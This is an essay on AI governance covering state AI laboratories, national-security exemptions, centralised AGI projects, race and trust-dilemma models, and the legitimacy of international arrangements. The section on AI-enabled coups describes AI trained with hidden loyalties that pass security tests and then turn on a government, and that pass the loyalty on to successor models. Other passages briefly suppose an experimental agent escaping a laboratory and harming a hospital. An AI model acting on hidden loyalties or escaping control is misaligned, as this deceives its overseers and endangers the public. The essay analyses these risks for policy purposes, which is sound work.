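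Government computing is closer to the frontier than these budgets suggest. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. The department also looks after the country's nuclear weapons, so the platform could serve security work as well as science. The department has announced Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so at the efficiency assumed earlier, Solstice could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks if it ran nothing else. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of mid-2025 used four to five times as much computation, which would take Solstice about two months.

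The government would find it harder to keep advancing than to catch up. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 200,000 advanced chips at one site in early 2025. Solstice's chips would be about half a per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. A developer also has to run many smaller experiments before each large training run, and hire staff whom companies pay far more than governments usually do.

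Congress could pay for more. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 per cent of American national income in its most expensive year, which today would be roughly $120 billion. That would pay for a laboratory on the scale of a large technology company, but it is well under half of what the four companies planned to spend in 2025.

The government could also take over the companies' computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. By directing chips to its own project, the government might in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. It would then have most of the country's computing power without building it.

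China's army also appears to depend on civilian suppliers. In 2021, Georgetown University researchers used published contracts to estimate that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later Georgetown study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 found many private companies and universities among the winners, alongside state-owned arms manufacturers. The most sensitive purchases are unlikely to be published, so actual spending could be much higher.

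A ban on private training could therefore have two different results. If state laboratories kept only their current chips and staff, the whole field would slow down, because the organisations that do most of the work would have stopped. If the government moved the companies' engineers and data centres into a classified programme, development might continue at close to its old speed, and only publication would stop. Outsiders would see no new models in either case.

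The American government's interventions in 2026 slowed access to AI models more than development. The government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). These measures did not stop either company from training its next model.

### What a model of the race predicts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

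A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams compete and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also makes disaster slightly more likely whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en). More teams and more enmity both lower safety, while a larger μ raises it because capability then matters more than cutting safety.

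The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five.

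The model has no separate rule for governments, but it can be used to compare policies. Suppose a ban leaves two state laboratories where five companies used to compete, and every team can see the others' progress. If enmity is 1 (full hostility) in both cases, the risk falls from 67 to 42 per cent. But armies may be more hostile to each other than companies are. If the five companies had an enmity of 0.5, their risk was already down at 45 per cent, so replacing them with two fully hostile armies lowers it by only 3 percentage points. If an exemption lets all five companies carry on as defence contractors, the number of teams does not fall.

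In the model, classified work is slightly safer. Two teams that hide their capabilities from each other run a 33 per cent risk, compared with 42 per cent if they can see them. These percentages depend entirely on the chosen values and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can prevent agreements by making trust harder. Governments tend to assume the worst when they lack information, as Soviet scientists did when they assumed that the United States had a secret germ-weapons programme like their own.

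### Two governments and an exemption

Whether governments can agree to stop work on superintelligence depends on what each expects the other to do. The table shows one government's payoffs for stopping or continuing, on an invented scale where higher is better. Its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Government halts** | 3 | 0 |
| **Government continues** | 2 | 1 |

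A government does better to halt if its rival halts, because winning a race still carries a risk of disaster, and to continue if its rival continues. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does. With these numbers, a government should halt if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival has halted.

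Without an exemption, inspectors can enter state laboratories, and the government might be 90 per cent confident that its rival has stopped. Halting is then worth 2.7 on average and continuing 1.9, so the government halts. With an exemption that keeps inspectors out, the government can see that its rival's companies have stopped but not what the army is doing, and its confidence may fall to 30 per cent. Halting is then worth 0.9 and continuing 1.3, so its own state laboratory continues. The rival reasons in the same way. Neither government's preferences have changed, but both continue the race in secret after closing their companies' projects.

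A narrower exemption could have the opposite effect. Suppose each country may keep a small laboratory that works only on defences, so that a government gets 0.8 instead of 0 if its rival cheats. The government should then halt if it is more than about 17 per cent confident that its rival won't cheat. This works only if each side believes that the other's laboratory is as small and defensive as claimed, since a side that doubts this has a reason to continue development.

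### Is the race a trap?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the situation is actually a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions held by people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. Katzke and Futerman then try to show that these assumptions make racing irrational.

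If China's leaders believed that an American project was about to make their nuclear deterrent useless, they would have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb it first. The project would be hard to hide because it would need huge data centres. If Chinese spies could steal the results, the American lead would disappear, but security good enough to stop them would make an attack more tempting. An AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped human control, and to gain such an advantage it would probably have to improve too quickly for safety methods to keep up. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

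Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer to stop racing if they could be fairly sure that others had stopped too. The more dangerous the race, the less certain states need to be, so imperfect inspections might be enough. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement might work if it covered only superintelligence, which would need the largest data centres and which no economy yet relies on. They do not think one would work for AI in general, because civilian and military uses are too hard to tell apart. Under the narrower agreement, they argue, an agency could keep its translation model, but an exemption for a secret superintelligence project would defeat the agreement. They acknowledge that control would be harder if better algorithms made the training run smaller.

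Roussel and colleagues find that a trust dilemma is only one of four possible outcomes. In their model, a leader and a follower each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they are almost level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. In the third outcome, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. The outcome depends on trust only in the fourth case, where both would like to pause but each fears being deceived.

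Their model is a useful corrective because what governments say about the advantage of winning affects which outcome they get. The New Indian Express points out that if winning AI means winning everything, as Trump and Bessent claim, the advantage is as large as it can be, which leaves the least room for an agreement. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they think governments and the public increasingly fear losing control. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The 15 per cent figure also comes from surveys of experts who disagree widely.

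Other writers question whether superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a rival has less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has less to fear from losing the race. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a seemingly harmless programme. Both points weaken the prediction of war, but the danger of losing control remains because it does not depend on what a rival believes.

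### Would one project be faster than several?

Central control speeds up AI development in some ways and slows it down in others. If only one laboratory may train the largest models, no domestic competitor can overtake it, so it can stop for a year to study a fault. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals has no reason to give up any safety.

But one project can also use everyone's chips. If five equal developers pooled their computing, they could do a training run five times larger than any of them could do alone. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, that equals about a year and a half of progress in algorithms. A centralised effort can move quickly when its government is afraid. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project's organisation in August 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945.

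Shared projects can also be very slow. Seven partners agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, and hoped to start it about ten years later. The current plan is to begin research in 2034. Partners in an AI project would also have to agree on sites, contracts and access to secrets. Katzke and Futerman also expect that strict security would deter some of the best researchers, and that a single site would be easier to attack.

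The effect on safety research is similarly uncertain. The MAGIC proposal acknowledges that a single laboratory could slow such work because fewer groups would try different ideas. A well-funded laboratory can reduce that risk by pursuing several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project did this, developing several ways to enrich uranium and a separate route through plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. Researchers inside one organisation may still find it difficult to say that its main approach is unsafe, while a rival laboratory would readily say so.

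A central project's goal probably affects the speed of AI development more than the number of laboratories does. A national project meant to beat China would end competition between companies but put the whole country's resources into competition between states. A global project would have no rival state to beat, but its members might still want to leave if it paused for too long.

Governments could also slow the riskiest work without centralising it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds for when AI that automates AI research becomes dangerous. Beyond a threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want the policy to avoid penalising more cautious laboratories and countries or concentrating power in a few companies.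 The proposal covers only companies, so a government agency automating its own AI research would need a separate rule.

### Who slowed down in 2026?

Some companies did pause training for a while. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the July hack forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks in August. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals. They are weak evidence of whether one could stop for a year, because each company chose what to pause and when to resume.

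In July, staff at the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,224 employee signatures when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, where he stresses that the signatories are not asking anyone to slow down now. According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the signatories wrote that "each company—and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their request covers the whole frontier and does not single out state laboratories for inclusion or exemption.

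In a separate letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That letter is about the companies' models, not models that an agency trains itself.

Dario Amodei (2026) went further than the July letter in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, in which outside evaluators would work permanently inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian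 ones.

The first two steps apply to companies, so they would not place an evaluator inside an NSA laboratory. The last step could reach state programmes, because at its most ambitious it is a full pause that includes China, and China is very unlikely to accept a pause that leaves the Pentagon free to continue. But Amodei also wants to keep China behind by restricting its access to chips. The New Indian Express sees this as a contradiction, because the essay asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Amodei could reply, much as Aschenbrenner argued, that a wider lead would let the United States slow down without being overtaken, though China has little reason to cooperate if it expects to be kept behind.

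The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI quickly endorsed the essay, but the two governments did not. Trump refused to slow down, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In November, Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily to follow them. He writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. Nobody outside the government could require a secret state laboratory to do so.

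### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The announced terms do not commit either side to slow AI development or mention military research.

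By 11 November, Bessent was saying the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Testing before release would not cover military models that are never released.

Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a system for reporting accidents rather than joint control of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit may have achieved nearly as much as US-China relations allow. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to pass on.

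A duty that applied only to companies would leave out government laboratories, whose accidents are the most likely to be mistaken for attacks. If an experimental agent escaped from a commercial laboratory and shut down a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government might believe it was an accident. But if the agent escaped from the NSA, the American government would have to admit the programme existed before it could explain what had gone wrong.

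## Who could accept such arrangements as legitimate?

A government that hides an AI programme from its rivals also hides it from its own citizens, who pay for it and would suffer if it went wrong. To be legitimate, an authority must give the people and states it governs a reason to accept its decisions, including those they dislike, and some way to check the people in charge and remove them. A monopoly laboratory that discovered new medicines and shared them with everyone would give people a good reason to accept its decisions, but if nobody could dismiss its directors, the rest of the world would depend on their goodwill.

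The political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a similar standard for international bodies in 2006. They thought such a body should respect basic rights, do something states could not do as well without it, follow its own rules, and have the continuing consent of democratic states. They did not require a world election, which no existing international body has had.

### Can a state judge its own secret research?

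Under a broad exemption, the same government decides what national security means, whether a project qualifies and whether the project is safe. John Locke objected in 1689 to rulers who judge their own disputes, because their subjects have nobody to appeal to. This can cause trouble even when officials are honest, because a team that has spent three years on a model will find it hard to conclude that it should delete the model.

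Secrecy makes it hard for courts to correct such mistakes. After an American bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused on grounds of national security, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment.

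Secrecy rules can prevent legislators from correcting false statements to the public. At a public hearing in March 2013, a senator asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. The director said no. The senator sat on the intelligence committee and knew that the agency was collecting telephone records in bulk, but secrecy rules kept him from correcting the answer in public. The closed court that reviews surveillance had approved the programme repeatedly, normally after hearing only the government's side. Three months after the hearing, Edward Snowden leaked documents that allowed opponents to show a court that the programme affected them. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it. A closed panel reviewing secret training runs would therefore need someone with a security clearance whose job was to argue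 against the agency. Congress added advisers of this kind to the surveillance court in 2015.

Exemptions also draw complaints about fairness. If a ministry may train a model above a ceiling that binds companies, the government is exempt from a rule its citizens must follow. Unequal rules are sometimes reasonable, and hardly anyone minds that ambulances may break the speed limit. But people can see the ambulance, and in most countries its driver can still be prosecuted for dangerous driving. An AI exemption like the European Union's removes the rule without replacing it, and outsiders cannot see who is using the exemption.

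Defenders of exemption can reply that somebody has to decide how armed forces use AI, and that if the state doesn't, a company often will. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance may have been wise, but voters did not elect the company and cannot dismiss its chief executive. An army answers to a minister or president whom voters can remove, the legislature must approve its budget, and military law requires its officers to refuse clearly illegal orders. Defence is also one of the few tasks that almost everyone assigns to the state, and the United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence.

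This is a good argument for letting elected governments, rather than companies, make the final decision. It supports an exemption less well, because voters can hold a government responsible only for what they know about. They can know that a legislature debated and passed an exemption, and in that sense they may have accepted it, but they cannot know how an agency has used it.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

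Central control would end the unequal treatment, but anyone who captured the controlling authority would gain enormous power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how a very small group, perhaps a single person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

Coups have usually needed many willing helpers. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect advanced AI to make such helpers less necessary.

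One way is open loyalty, in which a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. These systems would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as a human officer might. The proposed remedy is to write rules for government AI before it is widespread. Official systems should follow the law and not serve a party or a leader, and no individual should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

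The people who build AI could also give it a hidden loyalty. A project's leaders might train military robots that pass every security test and then turn on the government after the army has deployed them. If AI systems help design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on to models whose human developers know nothing about it. To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would have several independent teams audit models for secret loyalties, and tighten security inside the laboratory so nobody could tamper with training unobserved. Armed forces should buy from more than one supplier, so one corrupted model could not disable all their defences.

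The last mechanism is exclusive access. A few senior people could keep the best models to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy, break into computers and persuade the public. Their advantage would be greatest if AI took over most AI research, because the leading project might then pull far ahead. The proposed safeguards are to share advanced capabilities with several outside parties, to disclose what the models can do and how the project uses its computing power, and to give legislatures enough technical staff to understand these disclosures.

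A single project makes exclusive access much more likely, since no rival would have a comparable model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralising unless other risks require it, and to protect any central project against coups from the start. Their argument also counts against exempting military laboratories, because a leader who wanted an army of obedient machines would have them built where outside auditors could not enter. In the United States, a supplier that trained its model to refuse illegal orders could also come into conflict with NSPM-11, which forbids vendors from preventing the use of AI on which American forces depend.

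The full scenario requires AI that can do most of the work of an army or a civil service, and probably large numbers of robots, which take time to build. A leader already in office would need less, because he could use AI to watch opponents and weaken courts and elections without deploying human soldiers.

### Would one Western project be safer than several?

In an earlier Forethought essay, Davidson and Hadshar considered more broadly whether there should be just one Western AGI project, created either by merging the existing projects or by closing all but the leader. Forethought labels the essay a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions.

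They expect one project to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because it gives companies reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to judge. If Washington created the project to beat China, a president might find it politically harder to use a lead to pause development.

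The effect of centralization on information security is similarly uncertain. One project has fewer security systems that can fail, and the government would protect it well. But it would also be a more attractive target, and it might be bigger than all the projects it replaced combined. If three laboratories with 100 staff each became one with 1,000, spies would have more people they could try to recruit. Davidson and Hadshar think the government could secure several projects, or require companies to meet a high standard themselves.

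Davidson and Hadshar worry most about the concentration of power. If the project had no competitors, few outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government, partly because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other projects. A government could try to limit these dangers by, for example, letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or forbidding the project to lobby politicians and invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last, because a monopoly could drop a rule about sharing without losing customers to a rival.

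They conclude, with a lot of uncertainty, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. They also think that how well a project is designed matters more than the number of projects. Their conclusion depends partly on putting the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, an estimate many of their readers would dispute. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably accept more risk of dictatorship in exchange for fewer dangerous experiments.

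That disagreement dominated the replies on the forum LessWrong. One commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous systems. More projects mean more draws, and a single dangerous one could cause disaster. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of disaster, five projects would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one. The reply was that more projects also mean more chances to solve the safety problem. If each had an independent 40 per cent chance of solving it, five would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. Which calculation matters more depends on whether one safe system can protect everyone from a dangerous one. The first commenter thought it could not, because destroying is easier than defending. The essay's defenders thought that a single responsible laboratory could today change how all the others behave,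 but that this might no longer hold once AI could design weapons capable of ending civilisation.

The same commenter also calculated the risk of theft, using invented figures in which spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project. If there were three projects, and dividing the spies' effort cut their chance at each to 33 per cent, they would still have a 70 per cent chance of stealing at least one. On these assumptions, three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance at each fell to about 21 per cent, so each laboratory would have to be much better at keeping spies out than a single project would.

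Another reader said the essay had missed the main point, that centralisation would greatly slow progress. He cited fusion research, where he said advocates of one large, expensive design won most of the public money for about half a century and left little for the alternatives. Other readers answered that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics. Slower progress would benefit anyone who wants more time for safety work, as one of the essay's defenders conceded. Someone defending the essay later wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

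Several readers asked why there should not be one global project. One answered that the case for joining the American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the case for merging the American ones, because the US government can regulate competition between American companies, but no government can regulate competition between the two countries. Another doubted that governments would put more effort into the shared project than into secret laboratories at home, and expected their spies to pass all of the shared project's findings to those laboratories. An exemption for national-security work would give the secret laboratories a legal basis.

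### A voice for countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company or agency that trains frontier models. Their people would be harmed by any catastrophe too, but they have no say in what developers in California or Hangzhou train. Central control could offer them three things that exemptions don't. The same ceiling would apply to an American intelligence agency and a start-up in Nairobi, members could vote, and a joint project could share its medicines and other results with every member, as the MAGIC proposal intends.

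A shareholder's voting power depends on the rules as well as the number of shares. Suppose three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of a company that decides by simple majority. Any two can outvote the third, so the one with 2 per cent has as much power as the others. If one held 52 per cent, the other two would have no power, whatever their shares.

With its 52 per cent, the United States would be in that position on ordinary decisions in Forethought's proposed coalition. If countries bought all the unsold shares, so that every share carried a vote, the United States and the eight other founders would have 67 per cent. That is just enough to pass any decision that needs two-thirds without the rest of the world, which would have 33 per cent. Kenya or Brazil could buy shares and attend meetings, but its vote would affect these decisions only when the founders disagreed.

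Other bodies give their strongest member less power. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where the most important decisions need 85 per cent. It can block those decisions alone but needs other members' support to pass them. An AI project with a similar rule would be easier for smaller countries to accept, though the United States would have less reason to join.

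Countries that stay out have no vote. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 760 million people, roughly 9 per cent of the world's population. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Members could lawfully refuse to sell chips to outsiders, but their agreement could not make it lawful to bomb a non-member's data centre, because the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Enforcing Yudkowsky's moratorium that way would therefore need either a Security Council resolution or a very wide reading of self-defence. By contrast, most states consented to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms and were promised peaceful nuclear technology in return.

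Supporters of central control can fairly reply that nobody in Kenya consented to the risks that American and Chinese developers already take. If those risks are as large as supporters believe, outsiders would have a reason to accept a treaty that ended them, even though they had no part in writing it. They would have much less reason to accept a project that continued to build AGI, because they would still bear the risk and would also have to trust the project's members with the result.

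### What happens when one body makes the rules?

Existing international organisations give some idea of how a central AI authority would work. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. It defines centralisation as one global institution coordinating or regulating a set of AI issues, so its findings apply more directly to a regulator than to a monopoly laboratory.

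Centralisation makes an institution powerful. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Scattered institutions can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged a group of replacement chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree to reduce them.

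A single forum also makes participation cheaper. A small country or civil-society group can send an expert to one forum but cannot follow a dozen. This supports the claim that central control could give weaker countries a voice, as long as the voting rules don't deny them one.

Setting up such a body is slow, especially with many members. Cihon and colleagues compare a 1947 tariff agreement, which 19 countries negotiated in 8 months, with the trade round that began in 1986, which involved 125 parties and took 91 months. The later round lasted longer than the time that has passed since they wrote. They expect AI negotiations to be particularly slow because a few countries have much more at stake than the rest and private companies know more than governments.

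Lobbyists need to influence only one institution when control is centralized, and if that institution fails, everything it was responsible for fails too. A central body that achieves little can still block better efforts. Cihon and colleagues think good design can reduce these dangers, for example with clauses that make rules expire unless members renew them. A scattered system has a similar problem, because rich states can afford to send people to every forum and small ones cannot.

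The hardest choice is between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement imposed few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Cihon and colleagues observe that the leading AI powers are among the states most opposed to limits on military technology. An exemption for defence is an obvious way to bring them in, and the Council of Europe's AI convention has one. Under such an exemption, however, the members with the most dangerous programmes accept the least restraint, which is hard to explain to members that have no such programmes.

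States that dislike one institution may take an issue to another, which Cihon and colleagues call forum shopping. The United States and other rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property between three organisations until they got the rules they wanted at the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines and sympathetic governments also changed forums when talks stalled, and produced the 1997 treaty that banned the weapons. One central authority would make forum shopping harder in both kinds of case. A country that lost a vote on military AI would have no other forum to turn to, which matters a great deal if the voting rules are unfair.

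Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than having many institutions, but they do not recommend for or against centralising. They suggest watching whether the existing institutions conflict, cooperate and fill gaps. Their warning applies more strongly to a single project than to the bodies they studied, because a laboratory with the world's only superintelligence may be impossible to reform, while a regulator that works badly can be reformed or ignored.

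### What the public accepts

Public opinion cannot settle whether an arrangement is legitimate, but a government that claims to act for its citizens should care what they think. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany, Britain and Taiwan. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand and asked people to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate."

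Three uses did not directly involve killing: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt communications. In two others, AI identified targets for future air strikes or suggested attacks during combat. The last was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

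People in every country rated this last use lowest, but its average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Every other use averaged above the midpoint in every country. Describing the system as defensive may have raised support. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support, so opinions varied far more within countries than between them.

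Support for military AI depended most on whether people thought AI was good for society, and next on how willing they were to use military force. People who worried about AI's risks were slightly more supportive, though Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to be opposed. One explanation is that they think it would be unsafe for their country to go without such a dangerous technology. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for exempting the armed forces. The survey can't show whether this is why, since it measured everything at one time. People with more confidence in international rules were also slightly more supportive, so someone can favour both international cooperation and military AI.

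In early 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, American pollsters asked more directly about limits. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49 per cent supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, while 21 per cent favoured deployment. Americans may therefore be more willing to let a military laboratory study such weapons than to let an army use them. Gallup found less support for developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, which 48 per cent opposed. The mention of conflict in Gallup's question may explain the difference.

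ITIF also asked people to choose between two rules. According to its memo on the poll, 53 per cent said companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29 per cent said companies should have to give the military full access. Fifty-eight per cent of Democrats and 43 per cent of Republicans favoured company limits.

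In March, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults whether the military should have safeguards against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored the poll, 43 per cent said "definitely" and 23 per cent "probably", while 18 per cent said no. The question combines two issues, so someone who cared only about surveillance would probably still have said yes.

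A Data for Progress poll for Demand Progress, a campaign group, found that 53 per cent of voters thought the government should not be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access for military operations. That rose to 66 per cent when the access was for analysing American citizens' personal data. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a survey of 1,541 registered voters, found that more voters supported than opposed letting companies set limits on military use, though supporters were not a majority.

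All these American questions concern weapons, surveillance or what companies may refuse. A voter who wants Anthropic to be able to refuse the Pentagon might accept, or be horrified, that the Pentagon could train its own model in secret.

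## Can exemption and central control be combined?

A government can combine some exemptions for its security agencies with some central control of advanced AI. It could accept international rules for its companies but exempt its army. It could also accept a limit on the size of training runs but keep everything below the limit secret. Several published plans take this kind of approach, and they differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the agencies.

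### Certifying countries but not their armies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's regulator would license training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would check that each country's rules met an international minimum and that its regulator could enforce them.

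Members would enforce certification through trade. They would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A member that did not apply these bans could lose its own certificate. Most agreements require governments to organise themselves to punish a violator, and each hopes another will take on the burden. These bans would apply by default unless governments organised to stop them. However, the arrangement depends on a few large markets, and Trager and colleagues accept that it could fall apart if one of those markets left.

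The plan covers only civilian AI, which means all AI "except that built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes". Trager and colleagues limited it this way for practical reasons. Private firms were doing most of the advanced work, so the serious risks seemed likely to appear there first. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, while the federal government invested about $3 billion. Governments were also already discussing civilian rules, and adding arms control, which is slow and often fails, could have delayed them. Trager and colleagues still call military regulation urgent, want governments to pursue it in parallel, and hope that monitoring methods tried on companies will later work on armed forces.

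Civil aviation, one of their precedents, draws a similar line. The Chicago Convention of 1944 applies only to civil aircraft, but it requires governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for military ones. An AI agreement could include a similar clause requiring each state to keep its military models from escaping or leaking into civilian networks.

The line leaves out the competition that Trager and colleagues themselves consider potentially the most severe, in which states that are behind have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety. Trade bans also have little effect on a model that an agency builds for its own use, because nobody imports it.

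The definition also creates a problem with contractors. If a company develops a hacking model on its own initiative and then sells it to an intelligence service, the state did not direct the work, so the model seems to be civilian. But Trager and colleagues also write that the distinction depends on the "application context", which would make the same model military. A company would prefer the reading under which it needed no licence. Drafters could prevent this by treating every model as civilian unless a government had formally taken charge of it before training began.

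To set its thresholds, the organisation would also need to know about secret advances in training methods. Trager and colleagues suggest using the procedure that the IAEA adopted for secret intelligence after inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme. A few staff who had signed non-disclosure agreements would see the material, or a government would brief the director privately. A government could also recommend a stricter threshold without explaining why. Trager and colleagues still expect states to withhold some information.

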